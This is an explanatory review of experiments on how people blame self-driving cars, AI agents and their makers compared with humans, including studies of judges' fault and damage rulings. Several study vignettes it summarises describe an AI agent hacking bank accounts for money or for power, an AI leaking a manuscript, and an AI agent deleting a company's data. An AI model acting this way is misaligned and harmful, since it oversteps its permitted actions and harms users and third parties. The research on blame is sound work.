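The models' answers are still a useful check on the wording. For Hidalgo's stories, Chu and colleagues asked about the responsibility of the driverless car alone, without its manufacturer. GPT-3.5 assigned the car less responsibility than the human driver in all four stories, and GPT-4 did so in two. Their explanations mentioned that developers and operators should share the responsibility. Hidalgo's human participants still held the car more responsible, so asking about the car and its manufacturer together can't fully explain people's judgments.

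People's blame ratings can be turned into a rough safety margin, as with the betrayal weights of 1.33 and 100. After subtracting 1, the bottom of the scale, from each rating, blame for the machine divided by blame for the human is 6.92/6.42, or 1.08, in Liu and Du's experiment and 5.73/4.24, or 1.35, for the supermarket crash. Those ratios would call for about 7% and 26% fewer crashes, far less than the 75 to 80% implied by a demand for machines four to five times as safe. The calculation is crude because a rating of 8 doesn't mean twice as much blame as a rating of 4, and high ratings have little room to rise. But it gives no sign that blame for individual crashes could produce such a large margin by itself.

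### AI agents, medicine and everyday tasks

Outside driving, experiments are less consistent on whether machines or people get more blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story about an AI agent, a system that can take actions itself to pursue a goal. A user asks the agent to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated blame on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45.

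The user only asked for money, while the AI chose the crime, so that result doesn't show that participants blame machines more than people for the same act. When the user ordered the hacking in a later experiment, blame for the AI fell to 47 and blame for the user rose to 87.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. People blamed humans much more than machines for the same act. The human hacker got 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. When the hacker was following an order to hack, the figures were 87 for a human and 47 for an AI. The two versions used separately recruited samples rather than random halves of one sample, but gaps of 20 and 40 points are too large to dismiss for that reason.

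Theft is also deliberate, whereas a crash is usually an accident. People may save their harshest blame for humans who mean harm, yet be less forgiving of machines that make mistakes than of humans who do. An experiment could test this by comparing accidental and deliberate versions of the same harm, each committed by humans and by machines.

Carro and Lagnado also cite two 2025 experiments with different results. Brailsford and colleagues found that people assigned more responsibility to AI systems than to humans in everyday collaboration, while Qiao and colleagues found that people judged the two about equally in healthcare. *The Double Standard of Ownership* describes a wider pattern in which people generally blame artificial agents less than humans but often blame self-driving cars more. Evidence from crashes is therefore a poor basis for predicting how people will react when software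 makes a wrong diagnosis.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, also note that whether machines get more or less blame than humans depends on how the two are compared. They cite research by Awad and colleagues in which the automated member of a driving team got less blame than the human when both made a mistake. Participants judging such a crash can choose between blaming the human and blaming the machine, whereas the supermarket story includes only one or the other.

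### Punishment in games

People give up nothing when they blame someone in a survey. Some researchers have instead used games in which participants can punish a machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a fund. When participants discovered this, they would give up part of their own reward if the computer's reward also fell. They later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. People will evidently give up money to punish a machine, but the experiment doesn't show that they would give up more than they would to punish a person.

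A newer experiment, reported in Merz and Terrucha's *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, makes that comparison. Participants could punish a human or an AI in a "trembling hand" game, in which a decision-maker may intend a fair outcome and produce an unfair one, or the reverse. In the preliminary results, they punished mainly according to the outcome. Intentions had only a marginal effect, and only when the decision-maker was human. Punishment for unintended outcomes did not differ significantly between humans and AIs.

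An unintended outcome is the closest thing in such a game to a crash, so the crash stories suggest that machines should get more blame for it than people do. The preliminary result shows no significant difference, but it could have missed a small one, and an unfair split of money is a much smaller harm than a death. Delle Foglie and colleagues also recorded less anger toward machine partners, so the evidence for harsher treatment of machines comes from hypothetical crashes rather than games.

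It is also unclear what punishing a machine would achieve. Ungless and colleagues report that participants in experiments by Lima and colleagues wanted to punish AI systems but doubted that this would work as retribution or deterrence. Most were also unwilling to let such systems own anything that a court could take away. In another experiment, Waytz and colleagues asked whether an engineer should be punished, a company punished financially and a car destroyed. Those answers are hard to compare on a single scale, because someone may want the car destroyed to remove a hazard, without feeling any anger.

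### What could cause the difference

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people blame machines more. A machine's crash may feel worse, fall short of higher expectations, seem unfamiliar, or draw attention to the corporation behind the machine. People may also see more intention in what a machine does. No single experiment separates all of these explanations.

| Experiment | What it can test | What it leaves mixed together |
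|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues | Whether blame depends on the difficulty of the situation or on expecting a mistake | Unfamiliarity, higher standards and the corporation |
| Liu and Du | Whether blame and negative feeling rise together | Which of them causes the other, and whether the target is the system or its manufacturer |
| Chu and colleagues | Whether extra blame can occur without worse feelings | The system and its manufacturer |
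| *Humans, machines, and double standards?* | Whether a more humanlike car gets better judgments | The car's human image and reduced attention to its maker |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whether occupants' responsibility depends on control or foresight | Foresight and the lack of a human driver to blame |

**Higher expectations.** If people blame machines because they expect them to drive better than humans, they should be surprised when a machine makes a mistake. In their second study, Franklin and colleagues asked participants how much they had expected the mistake. The average rating was 5.35 for machines and 5.02 for humans, so participants reported expecting it slightly more from machines. But they answered after reading five stories that all ended in a mistake, which could easily have shaped their answers. People can also hold a machine to a high standard without expecting it to meet that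 standard.

Another of Franklin's results fits betrayal aversion better. Among people who judged automated vehicles, those who trusted the vehicles more also blamed them more. Trust in other drivers did not predict blame for human drivers. This is what one would expect if a crash breaks trust, but trust explained only 2.6% of the variation in blame. The experiment also measured the trust participants already had, so people who trust machines may differ from others in some way that affects blame. A proper test of trust's effect would have to raise trust in a random half of the participants.

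Expectations about the number of deaths may also matter. Huang, Chorus and van Cranenburgh, in research announced by TU Delft, found that people weigh deaths caused by self-driving cars differently from deaths caused by human drivers, partly because of a reference-level effect, in which people judge a quantity against the level they are used to. Human drivers already kill many people every year, so one more death changes little, while a death caused by a self-driving car stands out against a total near zero. That part of the reaction could shrink as self-driving cars become common, even if people's feelings about machines stay the same.

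**Unfamiliarity.** Participants in Franklin's second study thought identical situations were more novel when a machine was driving, but the study didn't test whether experience with automated vehicles changed their judgments. The Society for Risk Analysis describes a field experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 300 people rode in a semi-automated car. Afterwards they trusted such cars more and had fewer negative feelings about them. If unfamiliarity causes the extra blame, a ride should also reduce that blame, but if betrayal causes it, the added trust could make people angrier when such a car later crashed. Measuring blame before and after the ride would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

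People might hold a driverless car to a higher standard because a company is responsible for its driving. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and which found no support for the idea that jurors simply go after deep pockets. A fair test of this explanation has to make the same company responsible for both the human and the machine driver, as Rachlinski and Wistrich's taxi story did. Judges still assigned more liability when the taxi drove itself, so the presence of a corporation can't be the whole explanation.

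Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments added to the story a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. This reduced blame for the human user but hardly changed blame for the AI. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. If people react the same way after a crash, a manufacturer that accepts responsibility may not protect its car's reputation.

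In the second German experiment, the researchers named the car Alina and described it as if it had thoughts. This narrowed the gap in moral judgments but did not close it. The driving and the deaths were the same, so at least part of the gap depended on how people thought of the car. But the name may also have drawn attention away from the manufacturer. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports that describing AI systems as agents makes people hold the companies that create them less responsible.

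Joo found in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people who see a humanlike mind in an AI blame it more, which seems to contradict the result for Alina. Both results may hold, because people can find a choice easier to justify and still think that whoever made it should answer for it.

### Short stories and single answers

A vignette of a few sentences presents the cause of a crash as a fact. After a real crash, the company and the injured person may dispute the cause for months, and a sympathetic human driver can apologize or cry in court. These details could widen the gap in blame between machines and human drivers, or reverse it. *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (Hong, Wang and Lanz, 2020) varied whether the victim died and whether the driver was male or female, but its eight versions still cover very little of what a jury or a newspaper reader would learn.

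The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. Franklin and colleagues recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and acknowledge that their sample was not fully representative. In the first German experiment, 266 of the 360 participants were women, the average age was 27, and psychology students could earn course credit for taking part. Random assignment still makes the comparison within each sample fair, but the gap could be larger or smaller among older drivers or people who ride in driverless taxis every week.

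Chu and colleagues asked about blame once, after one crash, so they recorded a first reaction. The question named only the driver, or the system and its manufacturer, so participants had nobody else to blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership* raises the possibility that people who see harm look for somebody to blame and choose the only candidate they are offered. A second question, about the vehicle whose lane change set off the accident, might have shifted much of the blame away from both the human and the machine.

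## Experiments that find equal or less blame for machines

### When the person and the machine both fail

Most cars sold with automated driving still need a person behind the wheel, so after a crash people can blame the driver, the machine or both. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues studied how people assign that blame. Their stories involve cars with two drivers. The primary driver steers, while the secondary driver watches and must step in if the primary makes a mistake. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In a Tesla on Autopilot, the machine steers and the human watches. Toyota's Guardian system reverses the roles.

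A pedestrian dies in every story. In some, the primary driver is heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve, so both make a mistake. In others, the primary driver is on a safe course until the secondary driver steers into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver makes a mistake. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

When both drivers made a mistake, the human got about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two studies. The gap was 11 points in a study that presented the crash as a newspaper article, and less than 3 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the same kind of article. Awad and Levine treat this last result as a replication. The human did still get more blame, both overall and in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but a gap that small would be hard to notice in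 a jury's verdict.

The gap seems to have come from leniency toward the machine. In the first study, a machine that was steering got 68 points when its backup was another machine but 57 when its backup was a human, although it did the same thing in both versions. In the second study, a machine got 76 when it drove alone, 60 when a human was assigned to watch it, and 49 when it was assigned to watch a human.

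These results fit poorly with betrayal aversion. A system like Guardian is a safety device, much like a smoke alarm. If it steers the car into a pedestrian, it resembles an airbag that kills the driver, and Koehler and Gershoff's studies suggest that people should react to that especially strongly. In the first study, participants gave a machine that did this about 83 points of blame, roughly the same as a human who did it. When a machine of this kind merely failed to act, like an alarm that stays silent, they blamed it less than a machine driving alone. However, a job description is weaker than a maker's promise of safety, so a story with an explicit promise might produce a stronger reaction.

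Awad and Levine fear that juries will be too easy on manufacturers when the human and the machine both fail, leaving manufacturers too little reason to improve their designs. They point to American carmakers before the 1960s, who largely escaped liability for injuries to people inside their cars because courts attributed crashes to drivers. It took legislation to make carmakers design cars that protect their occupants in a crash. Awad and Levine suggest that federal rules may be needed again, this time for cars with shared control.

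The national sample does not support that worry. People still blamed the machine when they could blame a human, and both averaged between 65 and 70 points. Jurors who divided the damages in that proportion would make the manufacturer pay nearly half. The study also does not support the opposite worry, that people will be unduly harsh on manufacturers after such crashes.

### Taking over too late

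A human driver often becomes responsible for the car only moments before it crashes. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service to read 16 reports of accidents in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. The reports differed in how much practice the driver had been getting, how difficult the situation was and how long the driver had been in control before the crash (moments or minutes in some reports, half an hour or more in others).

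Participants rated fault from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"). The average was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28. Other groups compared the driver with the AI's developers (average 12.5) or with the company that created the AI (average 15.4). Changing "fault" to "blame," "legal liability" or "proximate cause" (a cause close enough to the harm to make someone legally liable) made no detectable difference either.

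Blaming a driver who has had the wheel for half an hour is reasonable, but blaming one who has just taken over suddenly is harder to justify, because people who have been supervising a machine are slow to work out what is happening around them. These ratings don't show that people blame the driver because a machine was involved, since raters might blame a driver who took over from another person just as much.

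Avery made that comparison with 130 participants and a bail decision. An adviser recommends bail of $40,000 for a defendant who would more typically have received $5,000, and the judge agrees. The defendant, a young Black man, can't pay and stays in jail until the charges are dismissed. Researchers later suspect racial bias. On a scale where 0 meant that the judge was definitely at fault, the average rating was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human expert. Participants therefore faulted the judge more for following a machine, but only by about nine points. If the same is true of driving, people fault the driver mostly for having had control last.

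In a further experiment with 80 people, half were told about research on handovers. Their average was 49, meaning that they blamed the judge and the AI about equally, while the average for the others was again about 38. However, the information clearly stated that handovers set the recipient up for failure, which comes close to telling participants what to conclude. A court would probably give jurors more neutral information, which would have a smaller effect.

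People may blame drivers because they don't realize how hard it is to take over. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested this with 250 participants. In their stories, a car drives itself for a long time, gets into a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails and the car crashes. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

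Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware of the road and less able to take over, but this made no detectable difference to how responsible they held the drivers. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to do something else. On a 100-point scale, they rated the vehicle's responsibility about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower.

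Beckers and colleagues argue that this may be unreasonable, because responsibility should fall as the ability to prevent a crash falls. But distraction is a poor way to vary that ability. It gives participants a reason to excuse the driver, who could no longer react in time, and a reason to blame the driver, who should have been watching, and these could cancel out. Participants blamed distracted drivers about ten points more than attentive ones. A cleaner test would keep the driver attentive and vary the warning from half a second to half a minute. If blame stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that people ignore the driver's ability to prevent a crash.

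The person in the driver's seat can take blame for the system's failure. Avery connects this to Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone."

### Working with an AI teammate

People accept more responsibility when they work with a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. The studies described a bank employee who processes loan applications with either a colleague or an AI. An audit finds that the pair has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay, but nobody knows which of the two was at fault. Participants either imagined being the employee or judged the employee, and used a slider to divide responsibility between the employee and the other member of the pair.

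Participants gave the person 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the other member was an AI. This held for both serious mistakes and minor filing errors, and also when participants were judging themselves, although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

Whether participants took more than half of the responsibility matters more than how much their share rose. In the first study, they gave themselves an average of 41 points when they worked with a colleague and 48 when they worked with an AI, so they still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. In the third study, the averages were 48 and 59, so participants who worked with an AI took the larger share themselves.

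Participants who judged two human employees had nothing to tell them apart, and most stayed near the middle of the slider. Replacing one employee with an AI gave participants a reason to move it. The results therefore show which way people tend to move the slider when the team members differ, in this case a bank employee and software the bank has installed.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, meaning freedom to decide how to act. Participants thought the employee had more autonomy than the AI, and in the second study this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of extra responsibility. Neither feeling threatened by the AI nor beliefs about whether it had a mind explained the shift. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen autonomy ratings that justified their earlier answers.

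### What each driver could foresee

People sometimes blame a human driver more than a machine that drives alone. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, asked 206 people in the UK to imagine being a passenger in six dangerous situations. Half read that an experienced driver was in control, and half that an advanced computer system was. Both had "an impeccable safety record." Participants blamed the computer more in five of the situations. They blamed the human more in the sixth, in which pedestrians walk out from in front of a stopped bus as the vehicle passes it.

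Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect a good human driver to see this danger coming. Passengers who get off a bus often cross the road, so the driver should slow down before anyone appears. When a child runs out from between parked cars, there is no such clue, and avoiding the child depends on reacting quickly, which people expect a computer to do.

To test the idea, they wrote pairs of stories that differed in how much warning the driver had. In one story, a pedestrian at the edge of the road faces the traffic and looks both ways before stepping out. In the other, the pedestrian faces away from the road and steps backward into it. Another pair replaced the bus with a lorry, which has no passengers waiting to cross. The 200 new participants blamed the human more when there was a clear warning and the machine more when there was not. This matched the prediction, but the effect explained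 only about 2% of the variation in answers and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.032).

It also fits poorly with the experiments by Franklin and colleagues, in which machines got more blame even in novel situations, where humans should have the advantage. People may distinguish between anticipating danger and improvising a way around an obstacle. If so, they don't excuse machines for everything humans do better.

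A driver's abilities also can't explain the results for near misses. In the first experiment, participants blamed the computer more than the human only when there was a crash. In the second, they tended to blame the human more after a near miss. The emergency was the same in each version, so each driver's ability to foresee it was too. Betrayal aversion explains these results better, because a system that keeps its passengers safe has not let them down.

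Zhang and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how much people trusted automated vehicles and how much they blamed them, which does not support betrayal aversion. In Franklin's experiments, people who trusted the vehicles more also blamed them slightly more. But only 103 people judged the computer in Zhang and colleagues' study, so they could easily have missed a relationship as weak as Franklin's.

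Participants blamed the computer less for the bus accident, but they trusted the human driver to operate safely in future at least as much as the computer. A company could therefore avoid blame for an accident and still lose passengers.

### When only one of them breaks a rule

The studies of handovers and teams leave some doubt about who did what. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, removed that doubt by describing a human and a machine that acted independently, one violating a norm and the other following it. Their three studies had 628 participants and covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants put more blame on whichever broke the norm, by about the same margin whether it was the human or the machine.

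That agrees with Awad and Levine, who found no reliable difference between human and machine when only one of them made a mistake. An exception is Liu and Du, who found that participants blamed a semi-automated car's automation more than its driver. But Zhang and colleagues point out that Liu and Du described the automation's failure as a "malfunction" and the driver's as "inattentiveness." Everyone's attention lapses at times, whereas a malfunction suggests a defective product, so participants may have been responding to the type of failure as much as to whether a human or a machine was driving.

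A study can also miss a small difference. If Meier and colleagues had compared two groups of about 105 people, they would have missed a gap the size of the one in Franklin's experiments (d of about 0.3) roughly four times in ten. Their results are good evidence against a large difference in these cases, but weaker evidence that people treat humans and machines identically.

Meier and colleagues also found that blaming one party more meant blaming the other less, regardless of which one was human. In the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, however, participants who saw that the driver was less able to respond did not shift the blame to the vehicle or its manufacturer.

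People blame machines clearly less than humans for deliberate wrongdoing. In the bank-hacking experiments by Carro and Lagnado, human hackers got more blame than AI ones. The experiments can also be used to compare a human and an AI who only give the instructions. The table shows average blame out of 100.

| Role in the theft | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
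| Hacks accounts when ordered to | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack accounts to make the money | 94 | 74 |

The human got at least 20 points more blame than the AI in every role, and the gap was largest for following orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human who obeys has chosen to take part, because a human could refuse, while an AI seems to be doing what its user told it to do.

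More freedom did not always bring an AI more blame, though. In another version, the AI decided for itself that it wanted power and hacked the accounts to get it. Its average blame rating was 73, compared with 74 when a user had asked it to make money and it chose the crime itself. Either people see little more autonomy in an AI that also chooses its goal, or autonomy adds to blame only up to a point.

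Carro and Lagnado also cite work by Stuart and Kneer in which a robot got less blame than either a human or a corporation for the same decision in agriculture. Malle and colleagues, whom they also cite, found the reverse in a moral dilemma, where robots got more blame than humans for declining to choose the option with the best overall outcome. This may be because people expect a machine to decide by calculating outcomes and blame it when it doesn't.

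### Partners instead of bystanders

The broadest evidence that people hold machines less responsible comes from outside driving. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies comparing people's responses to artificial agents, such as chatbots and robots, with their responses to humans who perform equally well. It combined 468 results from 146 of these studies, covering 23 kinds of response.

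Only 12 of the studies, with 18 results, measured responsibility. On average, people held the artificial agent less responsible than the human, with an effect size (Hedges' g, similar to Cohen's d) of 0.51. This means that a randomly chosen person judging a human partner would assign more responsibility than a randomly chosen person judging an artificial one about 64% of the time. The difference is larger than the gap in blame that Liu and Du found, and in the opposite direction.

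The two findings can both be right because their participants were in different positions. Someone who reads about a supermarket vehicle killing a stranger is a bystander. Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which participants dealt with the agent themselves or imagined doing so, for instance as a customer or as a player in a game. These participants have a part in the outcome and can take some of the responsibility for it. Responsibility in these studies also includes credit for success, and giving a machine little credit for a success doesn't mean blaming it less for killing a pedestrian.

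The difference also appeared mainly in imagined encounters. The effect size was 0.63 in nine online studies that asked people to imagine dealing with an agent. In three laboratory studies where people actually dealt with one, it was 0.19 and may well be zero. Three studies are too few to be sure, but the crash experiments all rely on imagination too, so their results may not match how people react to real crashes.

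In 18 studies of trust behavior, Zhou and colleagues found that people were about as willing to rely on an artificial partner, or take a risk on one, as they were with a human. If people especially feared betrayal by machines, they should have been less willing to trust the artificial partner.

### Machines that seem to have minds

If people blame those who seem able to choose, they should blame a machine more the more human it seems. Joo tested this with scenarios based on real incidents, such as software that labeled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each additional point on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind the AI seemed to have, participants assigned almost four percentage points more responsibility to the AI and about three points less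 to the company. The shares assigned to the programmer and the government changed little.

Because the shares had to add up to 100%, a larger share for the AI meant a smaller one for someone else, but it is still notable that the company's share fell. That result is a correlation, so Joo then ran experiments that varied how human the AI seemed. In one, some participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking and has a dog. The description raised the average mind rating only from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7, but the experiments supported the conclusion that seeing a mind in an AI leads people to blame it more.

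Nyilasy and colleagues found that beliefs about minds did not explain why people hold an employee more responsible when the employee works with an AI. This doesn't really conflict with Joo's result, because Nyilasy and colleagues were explaining a difference between a human and an AI, while Joo compared AIs that seemed more or less human. In Avery's bail experiment, too, participants assigned more fault to those they thought more capable of moral judgment. They rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18.

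None of this explains why machines get more blame when they drive alone. A car seems to have less of a mind than its driver, so on this account it should always get less blame.

### Which explanation fits best

The table lists these results alongside those from the earlier crash experiments. "More for the human" means that the human gets more blame or responsibility than a machine in the same position, unless the table states another comparison.

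| Condition | Direction of the difference | Supporting studies |
|---|---|---|
| One driver, sudden danger, someone is hurt | More for the machine | Franklin and colleagues; Chu and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| One driver, danger with a clear warning | More for the human | Zhang and colleagues |
| One driver, near miss | None, or slightly more for the human | Zhang and colleagues |
| Shared control, both make a mistake | More for the human, but only slightly in a national sample | Awad and Levine |
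| Human and machine both involved, only one at fault | Usually none; more for the machine in one set of experiments | Awad and Levine; Meier and colleagues; Liu and Du |
| Machine hands over to a human, then harm follows | More for the human than for the machine that handed over | Avery; Beckers and colleagues |
| Team makes a mistake, cause unclear | More for a person whose teammate is an AI than for one whose teammate is human | Nyilasy and colleagues |
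| Deliberate theft | More for the human | Carro and Lagnado |
| Participant deals with the agent directly | More for the human in imagined encounters; unclear in real ones | Zhou and colleagues |
| AI seems to have a humanlike mind | More for that AI than for other AIs | Joo |

Perceived control fits most of these rows. People tend to blame whoever they think could have prevented the harm by choosing differently. They expect a computer to react faster than a human to a child in the road, and a human to be better at guessing what passengers leaving a bus will do. In an office, they think an employee can question the software but not the other way round. They think a human thief can refuse an order, while an AI probably can't. An AI that seems to have a mind also seems more able to choose.

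Two results don't fit the idea that blame depends on perceived control. Beckers and colleagues found that people blamed drivers just as much when they thought the drivers were less able to take over, although the study's use of distraction makes that result hard to interpret. Perceived control also can't explain why people give a machine extra blame for a crash but not for a near miss, since the driver had the same chance to prevent both.

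When only one party is at fault, people blame a machine at least as much as a human, even though they could have blamed the human beside it. This contradicts the simpler idea that people blame a human whenever one is available and blame the machine only when it is alone. That idea would explain the results for shared control, handovers and teams, but it can't explain why the bus changed the result for a driver who was alone.

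Betrayal aversion fits fewer of the results in the table. It can explain why people blame a machine more when it drives alone and someone is hurt, and why they don't after a near miss. But it predicts that people will react most harshly to a machine whose only job is to protect people, and Awad and Levine's participants blamed such a machine no more than a human for steering into a pedestrian.

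## How judges and mock jurors treat harm by machines

Rachlinski and Wistrich gave their taxi cases to 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at conferences in the United States and Canada. The judges filled in a short form before a talk whose title didn't reveal the subject, and more than 90% of those in the room took part. Few experiments on blame have such a suitable sample, since a judge's view of a crash can decide who pays for it. However, the sample includes family court judges, who don't normally decide injury claims.

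### Dividing the fault

The case of the jaywalking woman and the flash of light went to 531 judges in Minnesota, Ohio and Texas. All three states use comparative negligence, under which a court reduces an injured person's compensation by their share of the fault. In all three, someone who is more at fault than the defendant gets nothing.

On average, the judges gave the taxi company 52% of the fault when the car drove itself and 43% when a person drove. The woman could be paid only if the company bore at least half of the fault. If her losses were $10,000, she would receive $5,200 with the company at 52% and nothing with the company at 43%. Among judges who read about the self-driving taxi, 67% gave the company at least half of the fault, compared with 51% of those who read about a human driver.

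The effect size (d) is about 0.37, slightly larger than the gap in blame that Franklin and colleagues found among members of the public, so judicial experience doesn't seem to make judges less prone to the tendency. Ten judges left the question about the self-driving taxi blank, compared with three for the human driver. Even if all ten had assigned no fault to the company, its average would only have fallen to about 50%.

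The size of the gap also depends on which human the machine replaces. In Minnesota and Texas, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave the driver one of three names, meant to suggest a white man, a white woman or a Black man.

| Who was driving | Average fault of the company | Judges who gave the company at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 43% | 49% |
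| Brad | 39% | 43% |

The judges were clearly harsher on the self-driving car than on Brad or DeShawn, but the difference between the car and Bonnie was small enough to be due to chance. Significantly more judges gave the company at least half of the fault when Bonnie drove than when Brad did, although the glare caused both to make the same mistake. Rachlinski and Wistrich suspect an old prejudice about women drivers. If so, leniency toward men explains part of the judges' apparent harshness toward machines.

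Patrick Lin's point that programmers have time to get things right could justify a higher share for the self-driving car. But the case contains no evidence about how the software was tested, and the similar accident rates gave the judges no reason to expect more of it.

### More money for the same injury

The other 436 judges read about a 31-year-old programmer whom the taxi hit in a crosswalk. The company accepted full liability, and the two sides had already settled his medical bills and lost wages. The judges only had to set damages for his pain and suffering. Two years after the accident, he still had a stiff neck, headaches that were sometimes debilitating, and a hand that went numb when he typed.

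This result is harder to justify than a difference in fault, because compensation is supposed to depend on the injury, and the man's neck injury is the same whoever was driving. Fault depends on what the driver did, and a human and a machine may fail in different ways.

| Awards for pain and suffering | Self-driving (172 judges) | Human-driven (167 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $330,000 | $256,000 |
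| Median | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Awards of nothing | 9 | 21 |
| Awards of $1 million or more | 23 | 15 |

The equal medians mean that the judge in the middle of each group awarded the same amount. The averages differ because of the lowest and highest awards. When the car drove itself, fewer judges awarded nothing, a difference that was barely statistically significant. More judges awarded a million dollars or more, but that difference could be due to chance.

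A few huge awards can dominate an average, so Rachlinski and Wistrich based their main test on the fourth root of each award, which shrinks large figures far more than small ones. The difference was still significant (p = 0.007). Converted back into dollars, the averages on that scale are roughly $116,000 and $81,000. This is good evidence that the judges as a group awarded more for the injury caused by the machine, but the $74,000 difference in the raw averages is unreliable. More than a fifth of the judges awarded nothing, many because they thought the case contained too little information.

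The difference was much larger among Republican judges, whose average award rose from $172,000 with a human driver to $365,000 with a self-driving car. Democrats' average award hardly changed, from $409,000 to $430,000. But only 86 judges identified as Republicans, the statistical evidence was borderline, and party made no detectable difference in the fault study, so the result needs to be replicated before it can support a theory.

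Judges may have awarded more because an accident feels worse when a machine causes it, for any of the reasons psychologists have proposed, including betrayal. Rachlinski and Wistrich also consider whether judges pictured a harder impact from the self-driving car, because human drivers often brake at the last moment and the self-driving cars in well-known crashes did not. They doubt this explanation because both versions described the injuries identically. It is a little more plausible than they suggest, because the company disputed how serious the injuries were and doctors had found no specific physical cause for them. A judge who imagined a faster collision therefore had some reason to believe the man's account of his pain.

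Judges may also have raised the award to punish the company, as mock jurors have done in other experiments. If so, the damages study largely repeats the fault study. When the injured person is partly at fault, a judge's disapproval could make the company pay more in two ways, by increasing its share of the fault and by increasing the award. With the higher awards alone, a company would need about 22% fewer such injuries to keep its total payout the same.

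### The company behind the car

Jurors' higher standard for companies could also be a factor. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a 1989 experiment by Valerie Hans and David Ermann in which mock jurors held a corporation liable for more parts of a claim than an individual who had done the same thing. But the jurors in Hans's later research, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, were also more suspicious of injured people.

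Both versions of the taxi cases name the same company, so its wealth can't explain the difference between them, but its role still could. When Brad is driving, he stands between the company and the injured woman, and a judge can feel for him. If software is driving instead, the judge has only the company to consider, and it may seem closer to the accident.

Charles Naquin and Terri Kurtzberg, however, found in 2004 that people held an organization less accountable for an accident when its technology failed than when one of its employees made a mistake. If the same were true of taxis, the judges should have treated the self-driving car more leniently.

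In an ordinary crash, the injured person sues a driver, who seldom pays more than the limit of an insurance policy. If the car has no driver, the injured person sues a company. In real cases, any extra severity toward machines will therefore usually be combined with any extra severity toward companies, and a court record can't show how much of an award is due to each.

A large South Korean study may help to separate them. Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, asked 6,200 people to judge six crashes each, drawn from a set of 30. Participants watched an animation of each crash, divided the fault and set damages for pain and suffering. The cases give the defendant's occupation and personal details, so the defendant appears to be an individual even when the car drives itself. If participants are still harsher on the self-driving car,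 their harshness doesn't depend on anger at a corporation.

The trial also varies whether the car is better than a human at predicting and avoiding accidents or only as good, to test whether people blame machines because they think machines could have done more. When the researchers last updated the trial's registration, on March 31, 2026, they had finished collecting data but had posted no results. In a pilot with 300 people, Cho and colleagues found some evidence of bias against self-driving cars in how participants divided fault, but none in the amounts they awarded. That agrees with the better supported of the two findings from American judges.

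### Blame that a machine cannot bear

Courts can hold a taxi company liable for harm its taxi causes, but they cannot make an AI system itself pay. Nguyen and colleagues studied how mock jurors assign blame when they would like to blame the AI system. Each of 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree judged two of four cases. In one, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which later reveals it. In another, an AI agent deletes business data from a server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

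Participants learned a simplified legal test of fault, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. Some treated it as partly independent of the company. Others gave it some of the fault while saying the company had trained it or set its limits.

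Joo found that people blame an AI more when it seems to have a humanlike mind. In this study, participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day assigned barely more fault to the AI in the cases. The results are compatible because Joo asked about the mind of the AI that had done the harm.

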